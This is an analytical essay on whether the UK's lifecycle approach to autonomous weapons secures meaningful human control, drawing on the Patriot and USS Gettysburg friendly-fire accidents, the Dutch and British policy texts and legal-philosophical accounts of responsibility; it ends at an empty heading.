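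A British paper from the same year, which Kwik quotes, lists nearly the same limits as SIPRI and the ICRC do: the type of target and task, time and space, the weapon's effects, deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms, and keeping civilians out of the area. The similarity may be partly because McNeish, of the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and Moyes both took part in the Stockholm workshop. But the UK wanted deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms only "where appropriate", so it did not commit to an abort function on every weapon.

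In a statement that Article 36 published, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign criticised the 2022 policy for mentioning neither control over duration and area nor the need for people to understand target profiles. Without such details, they wrote, "context appropriate human involvement" could "mean almost anything". They also pointed out that the policy did not say whether machines may identify and automatically fire on people.

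This criticism is compatible with Moyes's earlier praise, because he was reviewing a series of diplomatic statements and the campaigners were responding to a single policy. But the campaigners had reason to be disappointed. Two years after Moyes asked the UK to bring its approach together in one document, the government published a new policy that left out the most useful parts of that approach.

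The United Kingdom did not restore the list in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. It mentioned "temporal factors" and the physical environment as circumstances that shape human involvement, not as limits for a commander to set. If the 2020 working paper it cites is the one Kwik quotes, the limits are still part of the British account, but only by reference.

The submission requires training that teaches the people who decide to use these weapons how to use the system, what effect to expect, and that they remain accountable for it. The UK also noted that Additional Protocol I obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Neither requirement specifies what commanders or operators must decide.

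As of that submission, the UK had not said what a person must decide, at a minimum, for each attack. It had set no maximum area, duration or number of strikes, and it did not require anyone to approve the target, watch the weapon or be able to stop it. In 2018 it had insisted on a minimum level of human control, but it had not specified that level. British commanders still have to take the precautions that IHL requires in every attack, but the UK has not said where one attack by an autonomous weapon ends and the next begins.

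The UK says it is not more specific because the right kind of involvement depends on the context. The Stockholm exercise partly supports this, since no combination of measures suited every scenario. But the UK could still require, as a minimum, that a commander set an area, a duration and a maximum number of strikes before every launch, and leave the values to the commander. A warship captain in open ocean might choose a wide area and several hours, while an officer launching the munition near a road might choose 2 kilometres and 10 minutes.

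## What evidence is there that control at earlier stages makes attacks safer?

The evidence that careful design, testing and planning make attacks safer comes from interviews, table-top exercises, studies of recent wars and accident inquiries. Most of it concerns weapons that people aimed and fired themselves, so it applies to autonomous weapons only by analogy.

### A mock inquiry into a civilian's death

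Jayanti and Avin set out to test the British claim that existing procedures provide enough control and accountability. They adapted a war game published by RAND, an American research institute, to create a case in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt. They first ran the case as a role-play with experts in Cambridge, then turned it into a mock parliamentary inquiry and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as military strategy, procurement, weapons development, IHL and robotics. The interviews, which took 45 minutes to two hours, explored what an inquiry would need to know before it could hold anyone accountable.

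The specialists pointed to human decisions at eight stages: establishing a military need, technical design, interface design, testing, procurement, deployment, engagement, and feedback on how the weapon performed. Some of these decisions rarely come up in Geneva. During procurement, for example, somebody decides how many weapons to buy and whether to pay for their maintenance. Before deployment, somebody should tell commanders how the weapon has performed in similar situations and consider how civilians will react to its presence. During an engagement, one operator may have to hand control to another.

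Jayanti and Avin concluded that the debate about "meaningful human control" focuses too much on the final targeting decision. They recommended discussing the whole chain of control, and training everyone who works on these weapons in international humanitarian law and ethics. But they warned that political pressure and financial incentives could lower standards along the chain.

The interviews are good evidence that an inquiry into such a death would have to look well beyond the operator. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the specialists were discussing who should answer for a death that had already happened, and the weapon was imaginary. The findings, first published in November 2020, were preliminary and do not include a count of how many of the 18 people mentioned each stage. Jayanti and Avin still call control over the final decision important, so the study supports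 paying more attention to earlier stages without neglecting the last one.

### Civilian deaths in Afghanistan

Stronger evidence comes from a study of real operations. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, drew on its analyst Larry Lewis's years of work on civilian deaths and friendly fire. It argued that the Geneva talks rely too much on the person who pulls the trigger, because that person is often wrong. Misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw girls cutting grass with sickles on a nearby ridge. The girls appeared to be digging, and one seemed to be carrying a weapon. The soldiers' commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. Soldiers also mistake one another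 for the enemy. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties (17 per cent) in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war.

These figures include only failures of human judgement. If a soldier recognises a farmer and holds fire, there is no casualty to record, so the figures cannot show how many deaths the final decision prevents. One of CNA's examples suggests that it prevents some. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles because a drone crew had described them to ground forces as a threat. Analysts watching the same video had reported children, but the drone crew did not pass this on. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear.

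CNA's main evidence for earlier control comes from reforms after a May 2009 incident at Bala Balouk, in which US forces killed at least 26 civilians by their own estimate. The international force in Afghanistan began to plan operations around the risk to civilians. It used surveillance to learn what normal life looked like in an area, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for ambush preparations. Planners also placed troops and snipers where they were less likely to need artillery or air strikes. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions or increase in its own losses.

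This is the best evidence from real operations that earlier control protects civilians, but CNA gives no figure for the fall, and it compares two periods of a war in which other things were also changing. Commanders had issued new rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 without reducing the worst incidents, so early controls do not help unless they are the right ones. The successful reforms were made in the targeting cycle rather than in weapons development, and soldiers still decided whether to fire.

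Good design did not guarantee safer attacks. Armed drones had sharp cameras and missiles designed to limit damage, yet their strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualties at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. CNA attributes the difference to a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information, and stresses that the result applies only to that time and place. It adds that forces later adopted inadequate targeting procedures partly because the drones' design made them seem so precise.

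CNA recommends a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing, including late precautions such as waiting before firing and checking again for civilians. It concludes that human judgement remains essential. It also urges governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. That comparison would be more informative than any evidence in CNA's own study, which has no figures for autonomous weapons.

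### Where experts want a person

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries how much human control they would want at each step of an attack. *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes the six regional exercises in which they took part. The experts worked through four scenarios, all set on land in a war between two states. The scenarios differed in whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether it had people in it, whether its location was known, and how much danger civilians were in. For each step, from finding the target to assessing the damage, the experts chose between direct human control, a person in the loop, a person on the loop and no person.

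They were most comfortable with autonomy in finding and tracking the target. On average, they wanted the strictest human control when the weapon engaged it. The exception was a target at a known location with little or no risk to civilians. In that case, their views split almost evenly among the four options.

This exception gives some support to the idea that good work earlier can reduce what a person has to do at the end. However, some of the experts were reassured by information about a particular target and its surroundings, which comes from the targeting cycle and not from design. The legal experts also said that lawyers begin to assess an attack long before it happens, but someone must still check that it is lawful when it takes place.

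The exercises left out development, legal review and testing, so they cannot show whether better testing would have persuaded the experts to accept less control over the engagement. Persi Paoli and colleagues used the scores to start discussions, not as statistics. They concluded that a system with no human control or supervision at any step would not be technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. In judging feasibility, they assumed that technology would advance only gradually from its 2021 level.

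### The loss of an RAF Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A US Army battery equipped with Patriot, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began to descend, a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent the coded signal that prompts an aircraft to identify itself, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no reply. They fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

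The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, which identified eight contributory factors. The table groups these factors by the lifecycle stages in the expert group's 2018 report, though the board itself did not sort them by stage.

| Contributory factor | Lifecycle stage | What might have helped |
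|---|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them | Research and development | Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have |
| The rules of engagement let the crew fire at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified | Deployment, training, command and control | A further check before firing in self-defence |
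| Doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Deployment, training, command and control | Practice in recognising false alarms |
| The battery had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Deployment, training, command and control | A fuller picture of the aircraft nearby |
| The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used | Deployment, training, command and control | Getting the codes to the battery |
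| The Tornado's own IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about | Research and development, and testing, of the aircraft | A cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure |
| Planners had not taken the Patriot batteries into account when they set the aircraft's route | Deployment, training, command and control | A route that avoided the batteries |
| Instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading | Deployment, training, command and control | Clearer instructions |

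The board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that Patriot had fired by itself. A person made the final decision and followed the rules in doing so. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

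Six of the eight factors fall under deployment, training, and command and control. Officers could have dealt with most of these shortly before the war or during its first days, without redesigning anything. But clearer instructions about flying without IFF would have done little for airmen who thought theirs was working. The missing codes may not have mattered much either, since a power failure, the most likely fault, could have disabled every mode of the Tornado's IFF.

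The board was most certain that a reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch. The most decisive early failure was therefore in the Tornado rather than in the weapon that destroyed it. The UK's lifecycle account follows a single weapon from policy to use, so a government could complete every stage for a missile battery and still overlook a fault in the aircraft that fly past it.

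Patriot's classification criteria also show why an early decision may need a later correction. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made sense for designers who did not know where the Army would use the system. By March 2003, officers knew the enemy was Iraq. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, which would have required someone to adjust them for this war.

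The crew could also have prevented the deaths. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board found that they had about a minute to decide, but the US Army psychologist John Hawley later put the time at under ten seconds. In a minute, they might have radioed the neighbouring battery, which had links to headquarters, but in under ten seconds they could have done little except hold fire, which could have killed them if the missile had been real.

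Better decisions at several stages would probably have saved the two airmen, so the accident supports adding earlier controls. It does not support removing the last one, because only the crew could still stop the attack once the symbol appeared.

### Why crews trust the machine

Hawley led a study of the Patriot accidents for the US Army Research Laboratory in 2004. The team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes how the crews had come to rely on Patriot's recommendations without question, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. He traces it to decisions designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but the Army kept training crews through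 routine drills. It also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

Testers had found the underlying fault before the war, when Patriot misclassified some of the objects it was tracking in a series of trials. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training and procedures did not warn of it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Finding the fault in testing protected nobody because people at the later stages did not act on the results.

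The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the way Patriot operated did not suit the war. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, as they would need to in a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles. Mistaking even one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units did hit friendly aircraft.

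The failure had many early causes, but the board proposed strengthening the final decision as well as the earlier stages. It recommended fixing IFF, sharing more information between air defence units, and giving operators more control over what the system did.

Adding another human check did not prevent a second accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order allowed the system to fire. An interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under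 pressure.

CNA uses the same accident to show that many people could have prevented it at earlier stages. Planners could have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. An airborne radar crew had already identified the F/A-18 as friendly, but nobody matched their track to Patriot's. These measures would have given the officer better information or kept the aircraft away from the battery. They would not have made it clearer that a launcher in automatic mode would fire once ready. That was the responsibility of the people who designed the controls and trained the staff.

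Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He doubts that training can entirely solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert through hours of inactivity and then stepping in within seconds. But he accepts that forces need highly automated defences against large missile attacks, when too much human intervention could overwhelm the crew. The Army improved its training and added more oversight after 2003, but Hawley reported in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially in situations they had not practised.

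### The same problem at sea

More than twenty years after the Patriot accidents, the US Navy made a similar mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed another jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes an investigation that found many earlier failures. The ship's IFF had been faulty for weeks, and the data link that shares the positions of friendly forces had failed for about three hours that evening, but people on board believed that the identification systems were working. The cruiser and the carrier had also spent almost 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that their joint training had been too rushed for anyone to learn from it.

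U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of joint training and cohesion among the causes. It also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning the crew did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. Better preparation would have made the mistake less likely, as better planning and training might have saved the Tornado.

But the Navy judged the final decision more harshly than the British inquiry had judged the Patriot crew's. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, the investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology but put most of the blame on the captain. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available on board. The Patriot crew had little to go on besides a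 misleading symbol and an unanswered signal, whereas the Gettysburg's captain could have avoided the mistake despite the faulty equipment and poor training. After the first report of friendly fire, the officer supervising the battle took almost five minutes to order anyone to stop.

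## Can earlier control replace human judgement about a particular attack?

In the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents, poor decisions during design, training and planning made it hard for crews to judge a target. But good decisions at those stages wouldn't necessarily let a force do without the crew's judgement. British papers on the lifecycle have never settled this question and allow two readings.

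### Two readings of the British account

On the additive reading, earlier work adds to a judgement that somebody must still make about each attack. If the Ministry of Defence doubled the number of trials for a loitering munition, the commander would know more about when it makes mistakes, but would still have to decide whether to send it over a particular valley on a particular afternoon. On the substitute reading, good enough earlier work makes some of that judgement unnecessary. Once the munition has passed its trials and its legal review, a unit may launch it anywhere in the war zone without asking who is in the valley.

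A commander who allows a wider search because the trials went well is still judging the attack, so this case fits the additive reading. Earlier control starts to replace that judgement when people rely on the weapon's general approval instead of deciding where and when to use it.

British texts support both answers. In 2018 the UK wrote that machines might take over some tasks in a strike under "other safeguards", but its 2022 outline for a manual said that attackers cannot hand over their duty to take precautions. The UK's 2020 expert paper is harder to place. In SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) sorted governments' views on whether machines may make the evaluations that IHL demands. They cite the 2020 paper for a middle position, in which people alone are responsible for applying the law but may rely on machines where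 this makes unlawful harm less likely. They also cite it, alongside papers from Russia, Australia and the United States, for the view that the limits on autonomy ultimately depend on what technology can do in given circumstances.

If that is the British view, the need for human judgement near the strike will shrink as weapons improve, until earlier control can replace it. But the UK said that the expert paper was not formal policy, and the 2022 outline supports the opposite view.

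### Duties that depend on the facts of an attack

The legal objection to replacing human judgement about an attack with earlier control starts from the rule that those who plan or decide upon an attack must take precautions. Engineers who set target profiles and lawyers who review weapons do not plan or decide upon attacks in any ordinary sense. They also lack facts that no trial or legal review could reveal, because the military advantage of hitting a target can change within hours. Destroying a bridge may offer a great advantage in the morning, when an enemy column needs it, and almost none by evening, when the column has surrendered.

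Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report two replies. Some states and experts hold that IHL is mainly about effects. They see no reason why a person must apply a legal test if software can apply it accurately and as its user intends. On this view, engineers could program in the signs of a military objective and the conditions for firing. Others argue that if the duty to take precautions required someone to be able to cancel every attack until the last moment, forces could not use fire-and-forget missiles, which nobody can recall after launch.

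The point about missiles is sound, but it shows only that the law does not require control up to the moment of impact. Someone who fires such a missile at a tank has normally considered that tank shortly before firing. The argument about effects raises a deeper disagreement, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac do not resolve. They find that IHL does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires. But they observe that both sides expect the user to foresee whether the weapon's effects would be lawful. This weakens the argument that earlier control can replace judgement about a particular attack, even on its supporters' terms, because the user must know something about a valley to foresee the weapon's effects there.

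According to the chair's summary of the 2020 talks, which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac quote, a person's judgement had to be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack" to remain valid. The more likely the surroundings are to change, the closer to the attack the judgement must be made. It might hold for hours over an empty desert but for minutes beside a busy road.

A government could get around a requirement for human judgement about each attack by defining "attack" broadly. On one approach that Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac discuss, an attack begins when a weapon directly endangers someone or something. That could be when the weapon is activated, since everything in the search area is then at risk. The attack would end when the weapon runs out of ammunition, shuts down or stops searching. A week of strikes could then count as one attack, as the campaign group Article 36 fears. However,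 Additional Protocol I forbids attackers to treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective. Whether this rule also stops a weapon from attacking several such objectives on one mission is still unsettled.

The legal objection is convincing against the idea that design and testing can replace human judgement about a particular attack. It does not apply to the additive reading, in which earlier controls supplement that judgement. It is also much weaker against relying on a planner who judged the attack a few hours earlier, because the rule on precautions explicitly names planners.

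### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Netherlands based its policy on the planner's judgement. Two bodies that advise its government, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, published *The Need for Meaningful Human Control* (2015), which distinguished a "narrow loop" around the strike from a "wider loop" covering the whole targeting cycle. In the advisers' working definition, nobody can stop an autonomous weapon's attack once people have decided to use the weapon. They still thought people could have meaningful control over the weapon through decisions such as which kinds of target to program in and whether to deploy it at all. The campaign group Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, as the paper noted, but the advisers preferred to judge control over the process as a whole.

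The Dutch government took up this reasoning in its response. The green party GroenLinks objected that the minimum should be a person "on the loop", who can still step in. The government replied to parliament that autonomous weapons remain under meaningful human control if forces use them responsibly. It distinguished these from "fully autonomous" weapons, which it rejected.

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini consider the Dutch approach far too permissive. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, they accept that it may work for deliberate targeting, but find it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting, because planners cannot assess a target that has not yet appeared. They also argue that the approach "drives a wedge" between a state's duty of care towards civilians and its ability to fulfil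 that duty. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli loitering munition that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours. If the enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school in the seventh hour, the planner's judgement is out of date, and the state can do nothing about it unless someone can still communicate with the munition.

Amoroso and Tamburrini overstate one point when they write that the approach gives weapons unrestrained autonomy after deployment, because the Dutch advisers did want restraint. They wrote that humans have more control when a weapon has a narrow task, a short mission and stable surroundings, and that a long delay between activation and attack calls for more caution. But they set no limits on the delay, and caution at launch helps little once the facts have changed. The ICRC also rejected the approach, saying that control in the wider loop does not "adequately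 capture" what IHL requires (quoted in an earlier paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*).

This criticism applies even more strongly to the British account if it is read as saying that earlier control can replace human judgement about a particular attack. The Dutch relied mainly on decisions about a military operation, made by people who knew whom they were fighting and roughly where. The UK's lifecycle also includes research and policy decisions, made before anyone knows whom the weapon will be used against or where.

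The Dutch advisers later changed their position, calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in *The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021). They still wanted human control at every stage from design and procurement to deployment, but said that such control essentially means effective control by the people who decide to use the weapon. Those people need at least a basic understanding of the information involved and of the context in which the weapon will operate. This is the additive reading of lifecycle control, with a vague minimum requirement for the person who decides to use the weapon.

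### Responsibility among many people

Another objection is that each person bears less responsibility as more people share it. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac summarise the critics' fear as "if everyone is partly responsible, no one is fully responsible".

Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how this could happen in a criminal case. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The commander says that the software made a bizarre error nobody could have foreseen. The programmers point to their limited role, and the legal reviewers say that nobody can test a weapon against every possible battlefield. All of them may be telling the truth. A war crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, so a court might have to acquit everyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state would not fill the gap, because only criminal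 punishment condemns the act as a crime.

The Dutch advisers argued in 2015 that responsibility would shift rather than disappear. When a weapon selects its own targets, the decision to use force moves back to the moment of deployment, and the commander who made it must answer for it. A commander who sends a weapon into surroundings it was not built for, or gives it to poorly trained operators, may be reckless. The advisers conceded that there might be a real gap in responsibility under the statute of the International Criminal Court, because most scholars think it excludes recklessness, though national legal systems cover such cases. According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, others who defend shared responsibility reply that armed forces already spread their decisions over many people. They see no problem as long as it is clear who decides what and investigators can trace each decision afterwards.

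The defenders are right that sharing responsibility need not reduce anyone's part in it, just as a getaway driver does not make the bank robber less guilty. On the additive reading, an engineer who hid a fault and a commander who launched the weapon carelessly are both answerable. The objection is much stronger on the substitute reading, because the commander could truthfully say that the question counted as settled under the procedures, which did not require a fresh judgement, and the engineer could truthfully say that nobody had mentioned a school.

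### Control from a distance

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the best defence of control at a distance. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. People are therefore not responsible for acting under a phobia, because the process doesn't respond to reasons, or under brainwashing, because the process isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the process to include machines and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

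The first is *tracking*, which requires a weapon to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The weapon must behave well on a given day, and it must also be true that it would have behaved differently if the facts had been different. If children had been near the target, for example, the system would have detected them and held back. One illustration of a failure to track is software that scored well at telling wolves from huskies in photographs without tracking the difference between the animals. It looked for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures.

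The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system attacks. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the time of a crash but is still responsible for the earlier decision to drink.

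On this account, distance in time or space does not in itself remove control. The two philosophers partly agree with the scholar Mark Roorda, who argued that a weapon could stay under control with nobody involved in the engagement if commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. This gives the substitute reading a principle it otherwise lacks, which is that earlier decisions could replace a later one if the weapon would respond to every relevant change as a conscientious person would want. A defence gun on the open ocean may come close to meeting this condition, because almost anything approaching it at missile speed is a missile.

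Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged, however, that the robots of 2018 failed the tracking test because they could not follow the reasoning that IHL requires, or tell an ordinary civilian from one who appeared to be joining the fighting. Such a system would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack without supervision in unstructured surroundings. They accepted that better technology, training and institutions might change this, if forces also limited the weapons to suitable operations.

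They also criticised Roorda's trust in existing procedures. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but, after too little training, overestimates what the weapon can do. Everyone means well, but nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails. A lifecycle is particularly prone to this problem because it tends to concentrate technical knowledge in the early stages and responsibility for attacks in the late ones. Adding stages does not help unless the knowledge reaches the person who decides to launch.

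The theory offers a way to tell when a distant decision still counts as control, and it excludes most of the cases that worry critics. It does not answer the legal objection, and control as the theory defines it does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack still has the weapon under meaningful human control in this sense.

### A standard without a minimum

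The objection that "appropriate" involvement sets no minimum is older than the UK's 2022 policy. On 20 November 2020 the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) wrote to the Defence Secretary, Ben Wallace, with signatories from groups including Amnesty International UK and Drone Wars UK. The campaigners accepted that human-machine interaction matters throughout a weapon's lifecycle, but feared that the British view of control might "disproportionally focus on the early stages" of research and development. They wanted more attention to "actual, specific battlefield decisions", and positive obligations to control where a system operates, for how long, and what it may target.

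The campaigners were asking for the additive reading with a minimum requirement. Two of the three obligations concern the particular mission, while the third, specifying targets, is partly a matter of design. The campaigners also asked for case studies of how forces control their existing sensor-based weapons, and said that a collection of good practice should help states discuss new rules rather than be the final outcome. The ministry's reply in January 2021 did not define "human control".

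Without a minimum level of human control, what states do in practice may become the standard. Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that this has been happening for decades. Since the 1960s, designers of air defence systems have moved more and more tasks from operators to machines to cope with fast, low-flying missiles. Operators still supervise, but often have only a few seconds to decide. Loitering munitions have extended the trend. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, and many loitering munitions appear to have an unused ability to attack without a person's approval. Software that suggests targets now affects earlier decisions too. In Bode's view, a reduced form of control came to seem appropriate through many small steps by states, without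 any government deliberately choosing that result.

Bode's evidence comes from public sources, which say more about how weapons work than about what governments consider acceptable. A navy may tolerate very little control over a gun that shoots at missiles and still insist on much more near a town. Even so, the argument identifies a real weakness in the British wording. If "appropriate" means whatever responsible armed forces normally do, the standard will fall whenever their habits do. Bode does not want states to give up on the lifecycle, but to spell out what each group of people is supposed to achieve at each stage. (The Foreign Office funded the series in which the paper appeared, though the authors chose their own topics.)

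Amoroso and Tamburrini agree with the UK that one rule cannot fit every weapon and situation, but show that a standard can vary with context and still have a minimum. Their 2019 paper, which adapts a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, sets out five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
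4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

They would make levels 1 and 2 the default. States could agree on exceptions, such as level 3 for planned targets and level 4 for systems that defend ships or bases against missiles. They would never permit level 5.

This would stop a government from loosening control by calling the looser control appropriate. It would also forbid some uses that seem fairly harmless, such as sending a munition out of radio contact to look for warships in an empty stretch of sea. States would have to negotiate every exception, which would be slow in a forum where one country can block a decision. A less strict minimum, such as the campaigners' duties on place, duration and targets, would avoid forbidding those seemingly harmless uses but leave more to the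 commander's judgement.

The additive reading holds that testing and review add to a commander's judgement, so it needs a stated minimum for what the commander must judge. Without one, a government can reduce that judgement year after year and still claim that testing and review add to it.

### Does the 2024 clarification answer the objections?

The United Kingdom's 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General deals best with the objection about responsibility, because it keeps commanders and operators accountable for a deployed weapon. Its training requirement comes close to meeting the tracing condition, since the same person must have both knowledge and a sense of responsibility. If the training works, it would prevent cases where programmers know the weapon's limits and commanders only think they do.

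The criminal-law problem remains. The UK argues that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that a court may be unable to convict any of the people involved. Even if a rule makes the commander accountable, prosecutors would have to prove what the commander knew. The commander may still be disciplined or dismissed under such a rule.

The clarification only partly answers the legal objection. It says that IHL puts people at the centre of decisions on the use of force, and that human involvement must be sufficient to meet IHL obligations. If those obligations include a fresh judgement about each attack, the UK has ruled out replacing that judgement with earlier control. But the clarification doesn't say whether they do, or how long one judgement may last, so a government that took the broad view of "attack" could also accept the text.

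The submission still sets no minimum. The UK did use the critics' word "dilution" once, when it wrote that as technology advances, the processes for acquiring, testing and approving weapons must ensure "no dilution in functionality or accountability". That sentence does not mention human control over an attack, which the critics fear losing.

The 2024 text supports the additive reading of accountability, because the developers' work does not relieve the commander of any blame. But it is compatible with either reading of judgement.

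### An invented example

An example with an invented weapon and error rate shows what each stage can and cannot contribute. The weapon searches for missile launchers and, in trials, mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a launcher. As with the loitering munition, if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement among *n* civilian vehicles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate.

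| Error rate | Civilian vehicles encountered | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | About 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | About 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | About 39% |

The design, trials and legal review are the same in all three rows. The first two rows differ only in whether the commander chooses a remote track or a main road. In the third, the commander chooses the remote track again, but dust or unfamiliar lorries make the weapon ten times as likely to err as it was in its trials.

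The assumption that errors are independent matters. If the weapon mistakes one model of lorry for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with every lorry of that model in a convoy. For the same average error rate, clustered errors make a given mission less likely to go wrong but make the consequences worse when one does.

The substitute reading is partly right, because a lower error rate can offset a larger number of civilian vehicles, and vice versa. Engineers could reduce the risk on the main road to 5 per cent by cutting the error rate to about 1 in 39,000. Testers would need about 117,000 trials without a mistake to show this with the usual 95 per cent confidence, and the result would hold only for roads like those in the trials. A commander who knew that dust had raised the error rate to 1 in 100 could also bring the risk back to 5 per cent by limiting the number of civilian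 vehicles the weapon encountered to five.

But the engineers cannot know how busy the road will be, and the commander cannot measure the error rate from a command post. A 5 per cent risk might be acceptable to stop a launcher that is about to fire on a city but unacceptable to destroy one that has broken down, so only someone who knows which launcher it is can make that judgement.

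## How have Parliament and other states responded?

In December 2023, after a year-long inquiry, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*. The report recommended that "human control is consistently embedded at all stages of a system's lifecycle" (quoted in UK Government, 2024, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*). It added that this was "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets". The committee accepted the British idea that people control a weapon throughout its life, but it gave more weight to the selection and attack stages, whereas the UK's sunrise diagram had not ranked the stages.

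*Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a commentary by the British campaign group Drone Wars, describes the committee's members as coming from the core of the political and security establishment, and its conclusions as hardly radical. The committee did not propose a minimum level of human involvement, which it thought would be hard to set because so much depends on how complex and transparent the system is, how well its operator is trained, and where, when and for how long the weapon operates. But it wanted operators to have the confidence and capacity to override a weapon's decisions, and the government to demonstrate that its weapons would be under enough human control to comply with IHL.

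The committee also identified a gap in control at the design stage. Developers who build a weapon with other companies' models and tools may be unable to inspect the training data. If that happened with the loitering munition, the project team could not find out that the software had learned from only 40 images of armoured ambulances. The government replied that it was working to make the ministry's ownership of its own data explicit in contracts with suppliers, but this does not help with data the ministry never owned.

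### The government's answer

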